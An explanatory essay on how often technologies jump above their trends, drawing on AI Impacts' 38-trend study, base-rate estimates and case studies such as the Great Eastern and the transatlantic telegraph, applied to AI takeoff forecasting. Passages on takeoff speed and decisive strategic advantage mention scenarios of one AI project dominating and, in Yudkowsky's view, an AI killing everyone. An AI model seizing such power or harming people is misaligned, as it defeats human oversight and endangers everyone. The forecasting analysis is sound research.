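# Discontinuous technological progress: how rare jumps are, how much they matter, and what this implies for AI takeoff

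## What is a technological jump, and why do AI forecasters care about it?

A technological jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance that lifts some measure of performance far above its past trend. The usual example is the atomic bomb. Such jumps are rare, and most progress is more gradual. Chess programs, particle accelerators and transatlantic cables all improved enormously over the decades, but in steps small enough that they should not have greatly surprised anyone following the trend.

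Some AI forecasters argue that technological jumps are rare, so AI will probably reach and pass human ability without one. Others argue that the few jumps that did occur had such large effects that their rarity is not very reassuring. Both claims can be true, but people who hold them often misunderstand each other, partly because "jump" and "important" each have several meanings.

### How to measure a jump

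The usual vocabulary comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), in which AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, searched 38 historical trends for abrupt progress. The group kept extending the investigation until 2020. A metric is the quantity whose progress is tracked, such as the span of the longest bridge, explosive power per kilogram, or a program's score on a benchmark test. The size of a jump is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that it delivered at once. A jump worth 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one worth at least 100 years is large.

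Measuring jumps in years of previous progress makes bridges comparable with explosives, but the size of a jump then depends as much on how slow the old trend was as on how good the new device is. Doubling performance is a thousand-year jump in a field whose last doubling took a thousand years, but only a two-year jump in a field that doubles every two years. A large jump of 100 years in the second field would require fifty doublings at once, an improvement by a factor of about a thousand trillion. So where progress is already fast, as in AI, a startling advance can still be a small jump.

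Suppose a metric stood at 50 in 1900 and 100 in 1950, and then a new device reaches 400. If the earlier trend was linear, the metric gained one unit a year, so the device's 300-unit gain is worth 300 years of progress. If the trend was exponential, the metric doubled every 50 years, so the two doublings from 100 to 400 are worth 100 years. If the trend was hyperbolic, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, the next two doublings would have taken 25 and 12.5 years, so the jump is worth 37.5 years.

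Those three answers differ only because they assume different past trends, and the data may not show which trend is right. In 1925 the straight line passes through 75, the exponential through about 71 and the hyperbola through about 67, and records of old technology are rarely good enough to tell these apart. The same problem arises in real cases. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if we assume ship sizes grow exponentially, and 11 or 13 years ahead if we fit a hyperbola to them.

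AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* settles this by convention. The researchers assumed trends were linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases, which tends to make jumps smaller. They calculated the average rate of progress from the first and last points of the stretch of data they judged relevant, rather than fitting a line through all of it. They also subtracted the years since the previous record, so a metric that stands still for a century and then suddenly catches up with its old trend doesn't count as having jumped. If the device in the example appears in 1960, with no progress in between, the exponential jump shrinks from 100 years to 90, which makes it moderate instead of large.

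Because the measured size of a jump depends heavily on the curve fitted to past progress, AI Impacts added a second criterion. A jump is robust if researchers judge, without a formula, that it falls clearly outside any plausible reading of the past trend. This criterion is useful because a jump can be large without being robust. When data are sparse and noisy, a point can lie 200 years above the best-guess line without anyone having had good reason to be surprised.

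### Jumps, accelerations and first appearances

A jump is a change in level, but people often also use the word for a change in growth rate, a lasting shift to faster or slower progress that may or may not begin with a jump. Suppose that the metric in the example has no miracle device, but after 1950 it gains ten units a year instead of one. It reaches 400 by 1980, far sooner than on the old trend. The size of the measured jump can depend on how often the metric was recorded. If it was recorded every year, the first new point represents ten years of progress in one year, a nine-year jump, which is too small for AI Impacts to report. If it was recorded only every five years, the first new point is a 45-year jump.

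Land speed records are an example of acceleration. Around the arrival of the first jet-propelled cars, progress went from 1.8 miles per hour per year to 164. No record was more than ten years ahead of a single straight line through the whole history. When the history is divided into several shorter trends, there are four modest jumps, the largest equal to 25 years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts generally recognised a new, faster trend only at the third point, to avoid treating one unusual record as a trend, so the start of an acceleration can show up as a jump. The difference matters to forecasters because the old pace resumes after a lone jump, giving people time to adjust, whereas an acceleration brings further surprises.

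Measuring a jump in years of past progress doesn't work for the first appearance of a new kind of thing. AI Impacts' 2018 *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* illustrates this with Xootr scooters. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) On the first day of production, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. Because the number had never grown before, that step counts as infinitely many years of progress. The same is true of every product ever made, so AI Impacts excludes these cases when it calls jumps rare.

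This exclusion is reasonable, but it might miss an important jump in AI. AGI could be so new in kind that some quantity people care about would go from nothing to a high value in one step. AI Impacts responds that if the new trait really mattered, some older and broader metric would jump too. An AI that could suddenly revolutionise the economy, for example, would also be suddenly better at turning resources into profit, which people have been getting better at for a very long time. This is a good answer, but it depends on somebody having tracked the broad metric, and AI Impacts acknowledges that its search may not have looked properly at very broad metrics.

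### Important in what sense?

The second claim, that the rare jumps mattered enormously, needs the same care, because a jump can be important in three ways. It can be large, such as 300 years on the straight-line reading of the example. It can account for a big share of all the progress on its metric. Or it can have a big effect on the world, for example on lives, prices, output or power.

These can differ completely. Just after the invented device arrives, it accounts for 300 of the 350 units gained since 1900, or 86 percent. If steady improvement later carries the metric to 10,000, the device's share falls to 3 percent, but its size is still 300 years. Neither number measures whether the device changed anybody's life. A device that raised the height of the world's tallest garden fountain, for example, probably would not.

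The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in 1918, achieved little as a weapon, even though its projectiles reached an altitude 227 years ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' measure. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a digest of a 2021 debate about AI progress, describes the gun as more useful for its psychological effect than in practice. It adds that even in a literal arms race, it was easier to break a record on a fairly inconsequential metric than to transform warfare.

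Evidence that jumps matter in one sense is therefore not evidence that they matter in another. AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps supplied about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend it examined. That figure measures their share of progress on the chosen metrics, not their effects. To test the claim that jumps have outsized consequences, one has to look at how they later affected people who had never heard of the metric.

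### What depends on it for AI

The most direct reason for forecasters to care about jumps comes from AI Impacts, which argues that a jump on the way to AGI would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. A jump would also make it more likely that the outcome depends on the deployment of a single system. AI Impacts thinks both scenarios arguably require a large jump. Without one, whoever has the best system faces rivals whose systems are only slightly worse, and the best system replaces one that was nearly as good. If that's right, the case for planning around either scenario is only as strong as the case for expecting a jump.

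In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage without a technological jump. For the sake of argument, he assumed a gradual transition, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. During the industrial era, he argued, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the lead needed would be between about four months and three years. Technology projects often have leads of that length, and a secretive company can keep its discoveries to itself far better than a whole national economy could. He estimated that, even without a jump, there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

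Kokotajlo later found a flaw in this argument and published it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in unshared ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as it would if most discoveries were public, the gap in seconds shrinks. General progress therefore shrinks the leader's advantage just when the leader needs it, unless the leader produces a big part of that progress itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a short lead could be enough to dominate, and that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start might keep one. But he gave up his main reason for expecting an ordinary front-runner to do so. AI Impacts' requirement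 now looks better supported than it did in 2019, though it is far from proven.

The likelihood of a jump also matters for practical decisions about research. If AI advances along its trends, it makes sense to ask when those trends will reach human level and to expect warnings on the way. If a jump is likely, AI Impacts thinks research should turn to how to prepare and how to get any warning at all.

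Forecasters mostly frame this argument in terms of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI that transforms the world. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra notes that the classic definition of takeoff speed is the time from AGI to superintelligence, and that both terms are very slippery. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids them. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise, takeoff is fast.

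At growth of 3 percent a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, any growing economy that doubled within a year would automatically meet the test, because it would also have more than doubled over the four years ending at that point.

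A "slow" takeoff in this sense is continuous but still fast by ordinary standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which changes gradually from each millimetre to the next but is too steep to ski down safely.

Christiano's test also measures an effect of AI, world output, rather than the abilities of AI systems. Tom Davidson, a researcher who built a detailed model of the transition, distinguishes the two in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI improves around the time of AGI, and impact takeoff is how quickly its influence on the world grows. A takeoff can therefore be fast by the output test without a jump in any AI metric. Suppose the world economy has one part that stays at 100 and an AI-driven part that starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold every year. Total output at the end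 of each of the first four years is 101, 110, 200 and 1,100. A twelve-month doubling begins early in the third year, before any four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff is fast even though the AI-driven part never left its trend. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the same point about a fast-growing AI sector that starts out too small to notice in the world total.

Some people reject this measure altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, went through Christiano's essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come first, but he thought the framing missed what he expects, which is growth of about 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. World output would show nothing unusual beforehand, and nobody would be alive to measure it afterwards. Cotra prefers to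 ask how many years' worth of progress at the old human pace AI would produce each year in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, once it can do all the intellectual work in them.

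## How often do technologies jump?

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found ten events that produced a large, robust jump in at least one of them. The researchers picked trends where they expected to find jumps, so although the count makes jumps sound fairly common, it needs some care when used as a base rate (how often something has happened in comparable past cases).

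### How AI Impacts picked its trends

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. The researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, searched Google Images for graphs with sudden changes, and found more candidates while investigating the first ones. They have not examined, or have not finished examining, about fifty of the suggestions.

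The researchers then had to decide what to measure. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, they could track how much cotton it cleans per minute in perfect conditions, how much a worker cleans with it in a day, what a dollar's worth of clean cotton costs to produce, or how many workers it injures. They preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily available data. They left out metrics that would jump for silly reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and metrics that nearly duplicated ones they already knew had jumped.

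The researchers reassessed the past trend at each new record. They skipped records that had fewer than two predecessors or for which they suspected earlier data were missing.

The test for robustness then removes many odd cases, including Columbus's second voyage and Rouen Cathedral. The voyage was 1,465 years ahead of the trend in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but the trend before it was too short to mean much. In 1876, the cathedral beat the record for the tallest freestanding structure then in existence by about four metres, which counts as a jump of about 300 years because the record had barely risen in thousands of years.

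### What they found

AI Impacts counted 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can produce jumps in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, produced jumps in three records for tall structures. Ten of the events produced the large robust jumps, and another five produced robust jumps of moderate size. The other 48 departed from trends too unclear to make the jumps very surprising.

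Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) summarises the group's results. Of 38 trends, 20 (53 percent) contained some jump, and 12 (32 percent) had at least one large robust jump. The count of 38 is from the group's main page, and the percentages there fit it. Grace gives 37 at the start of her summary and 38 at the end, without explaining the difference, but using 37 would only raise the first percentage to 54.

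The other headline figures look harder to reconcile. Large robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.001 per trend per year, or 0.1 percent. They made up 1.4 percent of new data points but accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend.

All three figures can be true because each has a different denominator. For example, if a metric gains one unit a year for a thousand years and also makes a single leap of 163 units, its rate of jumps is one in a thousand years, or 0.1 percent a year. The jump supplied 14 percent of the total gain of 1,163 units. If people logged 70 new records over that period, the jump is one of the 70, or 1.4 percent. Large jumps can be rare and still supply a noticeable share of total progress because each is, by definition, worth at least a century of progress.

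Most trends had no large robust jump, while those with at least one got 38 percent of their progress from such jumps, so no real trend looks much like this average.

The yearly rate also depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. Suppose one trend has a jump in 100 years of data and another has a jump in 9,900 years. The average of their rates is about 0.5 percent a year, but the pooled rate, two jumps in 10,000 years, is 0.02 percent. When AI Impacts pooled all the years of all its metrics, it also got around 0.02 percent, though that figure depends heavily on thousands of early years with poor data. For a modern technology with decent records, 0.1 percent is probably the better guide.

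At that rate, a single trend has about a 1 percent chance of a large robust jump in a decade, and just under 10 percent in a century. A hundred trends would together average one jump per decade. If the trends are independent, the chance of at least one jump in a decade is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. They won't be fully independent, since the 14 large robust jumps in the sample came from only ten events. With the same amount of clustering, the chance falls to about 51 percent. The possibility of a jump can therefore mostly be ignored when following one metric for ten years, but not when following a hundred.

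### Where the jumps were

Jumps were much more common in some kinds of metric than others. AI Impacts separated features, which are good to have but aren't the main point of the activity, from measures of performance, which are closer to what people want. It also separated usable products from more technical quantities. The table includes jumps that weren't robust.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with any jump | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend |
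|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature, such as ship size | 16 | 81% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance, such as cotton ginned per worker per day | 6 | 33% | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 13% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Part of this gap comes from the choice of curve fitted to the data. At least 17 of the 73 jumps in product features come from two measures of the size of Royal Navy ships, and all 17 disappear if one fits a hyperbola. Without those two trends, product features still average about four jumps per trend.

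A plausible reason for this is that a determined builder can make an enormous ship by accepting higher costs, lower speed or less usefulness, but it's harder to leap ahead on everything customers care about at once. If that's right, a forecaster should expect fewer jumps in metrics that come closer to measuring overall value. The evidence is thin, though. AI Impacts had only three metrics of overall value, and while none of them jumped, Grace notes that they were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

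Four of the ten events came from three trends in how fast people, messages or weapons could cross the Atlantic. Jumps were also more common in trends without a consistent shape. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, while the 20 with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have any. This is partly circular, since a big enough jump will make any trend's shape inconsistent.

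Most of the jumps happened after 1800. This may be only because records are better, or because progress was faster. There is no obvious sign that jumps have become more frequent since then, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

### Starting from a list that nobody chose for its jumps

A base rate should ideally come from technologies that nobody picked for being abrupt. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried this in 2020 with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called the jump "big" for 12 technologies, or 24 percent of the list.

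These were judgements about history, and Sempere did not measure trends. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) rates aviation as a big jump, for instance, because he considered the Wright brothers more analytical and capable than anybody before them. AI Impacts has a stricter standard for a large robust jump, so Sempere assumed that about a third of his big jumps would meet it. That gives 4 technologies in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to roughly 10 percent.

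He also estimated how long jumps take to arrive. Counting from the first mention of a technology, the average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years, or a chance of about 0.1 percent a year. This number didn't seem very informative, because people dreamed of flying machines for centuries before anybody could build one. He then excluded printing and counted from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later. The average wait fell to 88 years, or a chance of roughly 1 percent a year for a technology that jumps at some point. Multiplying this by the 10 percent chance that a technology jumps at all gives 0.1 percent a year.

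That is exactly AI Impacts' figure, but the match gives it less support than it seems to. Sempere assumed one-third, which is close to AI Impacts' own 32 percent, so the two estimates aren't really independent. Changing the starting date and leaving out printing raised his yearly rate twelvefold. He also measured the waits for big jumps but applied them to the large robust ones, which are rarer.

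Rick Korzekwa, an AI Impacts researcher, thought the approach was reasonable but the answer might be too high. In his account, a technology in AI Impacts' study had to pass several filters. Somebody had to suggest it, and it had to look promising after quick research, before the researchers collected data and measured jumps. The 32 percent is the share that got through the later filters. Sempere's 24 percent is roughly the share of all technologies that would get through the earlier ones, so it makes sense to multiply the two.

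Korzekwa could also check the one-third assumption, because the two lists overlapped on eight technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of the seven. This suggests one-third is slightly too low. But Korzekwa's main worry was that some entries on Sempere's list were whole fields, such as robotics, while others were narrow technologies, such as condoms. A field counts if any one of its many technologies jumps, so the rate for a specific technology should be substantially lower.

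Sempere tested this by dividing his list into broad and narrow entries. He found big jumps in 24 percent of each group. A dozen big jumps are too few to settle the question, but the result doesn't support Korzekwa's explanation. Korzekwa thought that AI might be best treated as a broad field, in which case the higher rate is about right. He added that many jumps within such a field, such as a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer, wouldn't matter much for safety.

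### What product costs add

Data on the costs of ordinary products provide a separate check, because the people who compiled them weren't looking for jumps. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, began with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. The list includes transistors, solar panels, milk, beer and many chemicals. The researchers made more than 6,000 forecasts from successive points in the past, each using only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with what happened.

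Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the technology's cost in year t, μ is the usual yearly change in yₜ, and nₜ is that year's random shock. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if solar panels become unexpectedly cheap this year, next year's forecast starts from the new, lower price.

The typical shock was about as big as a year's normal improvement. Across the 53 technologies, the standard deviation of the shocks was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a product that gets about 10 percent cheaper each year, the standard deviation is just under 0.10, or about one year of progress. Solar panels improved at about that rate, but their shocks had a larger standard deviation of 0.15, or about a year and a half of progress.

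A ten-year jump in the price of solar panels would therefore require the price to fall by two-thirds in a single year, a shock nearly seven times the usual size. If shocks follow a normal distribution, this essentially never happens. If big jumps were at all common, the forecast errors would have heavy tails, meaning many more extreme errors than a normal distribution allows. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of that. Trends did sometimes break, but not so often or so badly that forecasting stopped working. At long horizons, progress fell short of the forecasts more often than it exceeded them.

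Costs can still drift far from their trend without a jump, because shocks accumulate and one good year tends to follow another. With 33 years of data on solar panels, the model's ten-year forecasts are typically off by about seven years of progress, or a factor of two in price. Someone who checked the price only once a decade could easily mistake this drift for a jump.

Knowing future production would do little to reduce the surprises, judging by a test on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). Experience curves assume that factories learn by making things, so that cost falls by a constant factor every time cumulative production doubles. The researchers gave the method the true future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, and its errors were still similar to those of a simple time trend. Cumulative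 production usually grows exponentially and quite smoothly, so the two methods make nearly the same forecast.

All this is good evidence against frequent jumps in cost, but much weaker evidence about rare ones, because the 53 series add up to only about 1,000 years of data. At AI Impacts' rate of 0.1 percent a year, the whole collection would contain one large robust jump on average, and there would be a 37 percent chance of finding none. The cost data therefore can't distinguish that rate from one ten times lower.

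Cost data also leave out the cases where jumps seem most likely. A product has no cost history until somebody makes it, so the data can't include the arrival of something wholly new. And cost reflects many features of a product and its manufacture, so it should change more smoothly than a record for size or speed.

### How far to trust the numbers

AI Impacts' figures probably overstate how often technologies jump, because the researchers looked for trends with jumps in them. For this reason, they describe the result as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. They also studied many trends for only part of their history, so they could have missed jumps at other times, but it would be surprising if this made up for selecting trends that seemed to have jumps.

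Even so, Grace concluded in 2020 that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had once taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. But the group later received better suggestions and found many jumps where it wasn't particularly looking for them, so she decided that the earlier searches hadn't been very effective. More systematic methods had also found jumps that nobody would notice by eye, although she was less sure that these mattered. Her revision is compatible with the selection problem, because AI Impacts can overstate the chance that an arbitrary trend jumps even if the world contains more jumps than she used to believe.

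Poor data can create false jumps as well as hide real ones. In AI Impacts' figures, two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 are each more than a thousand years ahead of their time. It's much more likely that records of some earlier gins have been lost. The robustness test is meant to catch such cases, but Sempere complained that it also excludes real jumps whose data are poor or ambiguous, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press. Grace excluded that case because prices had apparently fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment, and because the data were too uncertain to conclude much.

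Reasonable people could decide that one either way. Grace expected a few such mistakes. She wouldn't have been surprised if closer study changed the list of ten by one or two events, but she would have been surprised if it gained or lost more than three. Her estimate covers errors within the trends she studied, but not the choice of trends.

A more radical complaint, from a critic of Sempere's study, is that anyone who searches enough archives can find a metric that makes an invention look continuous. The critic's example was that even the coronavirus pandemic was a smooth line on a graph of cases. The critic is right that the choice of metric matters a great deal. Sempere called aviation a big jump. AI Impacts found only one jump in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, which came in 1956 and was equal to 19 years of progress at the previous rate. But the first non-stop flight across the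 Atlantic, in 1919, was 351 years ahead of the trend for crossing the ocean, because the earlier records belonged to ships.

The size of a jump also depends on the assumed curve, as it did for the *Great Eastern*. In an earlier study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere looked at the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured as the proportion of time saved. The second measure is more sensible, because the trend in hours would soon have predicted negative travel times.

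However, this complaint gets the direction of AI Impacts' bias wrong, because the researchers favoured metrics that seemed likely to jump and counted an event if it produced a jump in any one of them. The more serious danger is that anyone who tries enough metrics will eventually find a jump. The measured frequency of jumps also depends on how one groups the metrics. Large robust jumps appeared in 12 of 38 trends (32 percent), but in 9 of the 21 areas of technology studied (43 percent).

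Nobody can list every possible metric, so there is no single true frequency of technological jumps, and a forecaster has to choose which metrics matter. For a single chosen measure of performance, a reasonable starting estimate is about a 1 percent chance of a jump per decade, though that is probably on the high side. The same evidence makes a jump in at least one of a hundred measures about as likely as not within a decade.

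## Did the largest measured jumps change the world?

Of the ten events behind the large robust jumps, two, the atomic bomb and the first missile that could cross an ocean, helped shape the second half of the twentieth century. The others include a tomb, a bridge and a ship that lost its owners a lot of money.

The table lists the jump sizes that AI Impacts (2015) measured and what followed each jump over about the next twenty years. That is long enough for people to put an invention to use, but short enough that its effects can mostly be told apart from those of later inventions. The last column is a judgement, because the effects of pyramids and missiles can't be measured in a common unit.

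| Event | Metric | Size of jump | Effect within about twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | About 8,500 years | Little, apart from more pyramids |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years | Cable failed within weeks |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 years | Heavy losses, then work laying cables |
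| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 years | Closer prices and more trade |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 years | About 250 deaths, no effect on the outcome of the war |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 years | Small at first; regular aeroplane passenger service began in 1939 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 years | Easier travel between New York and New Jersey |
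| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 years | Two destroyed cities, an arms race and mutual deterrence |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 years | Over a thousand missiles on each side, with about half an hour's warning of attack |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 years | Laboratory instruments, radio filters and trial power cables |

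### Records that few people needed

The largest jump on the list may well be the least consequential. Grace notes that the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, before the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5. Egyptians built four taller pyramids over the next century or so, the last of them 146.5 metres high, and no structure was taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The jump counts as 8,500 years of progress mainly because the earlier trend was so slow. The height of a king's tomb probably made little difference to anyone except the workers who built it.

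The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record span in 1931. By 2016 it was the busiest motor-vehicle bridge in the world because of its location, and an extra pier in the middle would have made no difference to drivers. The bridge did influence engineers. Its deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick, when 60 times was more usual, and its designer justified this with a theory that nobody had yet confirmed. Other engineers also built slender decks until wind tore apart the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State in 1940.

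The Paris Gun set an altitude record because the German army wanted to hit Paris from 75 miles away, and a shell has to go very high to travel that far. The gun carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody thought it worth building. If so, the jump reflects a change in what the army wanted more than a change in what engineers could do.

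YBa2Cu3O7 looked far more promising. It is a superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C), but YBa2Cu3O7 superconducts at over 90. This was a practical advance as well as a record, because the material can be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and costs far less than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. The record temperature also began to rise much faster, at 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41 by AI Impacts' estimate.

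Even so, for twenty years the material mostly stayed in laboratories, apart from some filters for mobile-phone masts and trials in power grids. Temperature was only one of the obstacles to using superconductors. They are most useful as long wires, and YBa2Cu3O7 is a brittle ceramic that carries large currents only when its crystals line up. Manufacturers needed decades to learn to make good tape from it. In 2017 the US National High Magnetic Field Laboratory used such tape in a record-breaking research magnet, and developers of fusion reactors have since built powerful magnets from closely related materials. Most hospital scanners still use an older alloy that needs liquid helium. The 1987 jump may still matter a great deal, especially if fusion works.

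### A ship forty years too early

The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. When it launched in 1858, it was 211 metres long and about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships because it has no long record for ships in general. The comparison seems fair, since the world's largest ship three years before the *Great Eastern* was only slightly bigger than those warships. The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight.

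The much smaller hyperbolic figures, 11 and 13 years, come from a curve that fits the warships surprisingly well:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants. If the formula holds, one divided by the cube of tonnage falls in a straight line over time, as it roughly does for the warships. That line reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula predicts an infinitely large ship. A ship launched in 1858 therefore can't be more than 11 years ahead of the curve, however big it is. The *Great Eastern* gets this maximum score, and a much larger ship would have scored the same. The hyperbola may describe the past better than an exponential does, but it's a poor way to measure how surprising a ship was just before the curve broke down.

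Another approach, which doesn't require a curve, is to measure how long other builders took to catch up. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere looked at the length of passenger ships and found that other builders took 41 years to produce a longer ship. They took 43 years to exceed the ship's internal volume and 55 to exceed its passenger capacity. By this standard the ship was roughly forty or fifty years ahead of its time, which seems more sensible than either 11 or 416 years.

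It was also a commercial failure. The Far East route never had enough traffic to fill it, so the owners put it on the Atlantic route, where smaller ships were faster. Its first American venture brought in $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000 and owed $5,000 a day in interest. A boiler explosion had already killed six people on the maiden voyage. Later a rock tore an 83-foot gash in the hull, and no dry dock in the United States was big enough to repair it. In 1864, after years of losses, the owners sold the ship.

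Brunel hadn't planned for the ship to lay telegraph cables, but it then laid the second transatlantic cable in 1866 and went on laying cables until 1874. Grace points out that other ships had laid the first one, so such an enormous vessel probably wasn't strictly necessary, although the second cable was about twice as heavy. The *Great Eastern* also introduced the double hull to shipbuilding, which safety rules now require, but neither this nor the cable-laying had much to do with carrying 4,000 people to Australia.

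### The cable that worked

Until 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took over a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the first telegraph cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a 140-character message, a length the researchers chose somewhat arbitrarily. The length matters because the cable was slow. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took more than 16 hours to send, and at that rate a message of about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed within weeks, and a Boston newspaper wondered whether it had been a hoax.

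The second cable, in 1866, kept working, unlike the first. It could send a short message nearly 80 times as fast as the first cable, which had been only about 32 times as fast as the best ship. Yet AI Impacts measures the second cable as the smaller jump, worth 1,335 years of progress, because the first cable had already entered the record and made the past trend much steeper.

The successful cable had measurable economic effects. In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) studied the cotton trade between New York and Liverpool using daily newspaper reports from both cities. Her data cover 604 working days, from a year before the cable to a year after it. Cotton suited the study because it was the most important good the two countries traded, and both markets quoted prices for the same grade.

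The transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time news took to get from Liverpool to New York from about ten days to a little over a day. Before the cable, the delay made exporting cotton risky. On 30 September 1865, for example, demand from mills pushed the Liverpool cotton price up by 12 percent within two days. Merchants in New York found out on 9 October, and their own prices and exports promptly rose.

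The average gap between the two prices fell by 35 percent, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound, and its variance fell by 93 percent. Average daily exports from New York to Liverpool rose by 37 percent. Daily exports also became much more variable, because merchants could now adjust their cotton shipments to the mills' demand.

The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Steinwender therefore checked whether prices responded to the information itself. Before the cable, New York prices followed the ten-day-old Liverpool price that came by steamship, and not the previous day's price, which nobody in New York knew yet. After the cable, they followed the previous day's price instead. Bad weather that delayed steamships and faults that interrupted the cable also tended to widen the gap between New York and Liverpool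 prices, though the evidence within each year is less precise. The timing of the cable was also largely luck. It was the fifth attempt in almost ten years, so merchants could hardly have planned around it.

Steinwender estimates that the cable's benefit equaled 8 percent of the yearly value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of this came from sending cotton at better times, and the rest from sending more of it. Cotton made up more than half of US exports at mid-century, so the gain would be worth at least 4 percent of all US exports. This is a large return on one cable, but much smaller than the effect of an industrial revolution.

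The estimate leaves out slower effects, such as the growth of trading in cotton futures. Wache (2023) studied telegraph cables around the world and estimated that they more than doubled the flow of capital from Britain. He used the ruggedness of the seabed, which made some routes harder to connect, to separate the effect of cables from that of the business that attracted them. But this result covers decades of cable-laying, and most of it comes from the steady growth of a network that began with the jump of 1866.

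### A much bigger bomb, but not a cheaper one

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that jumps can be enormously important. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same job as one kilogram of that explosive. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from around 0.5 to around 2 on this scale. In 1945, the atomic bomb reached about 4,500.

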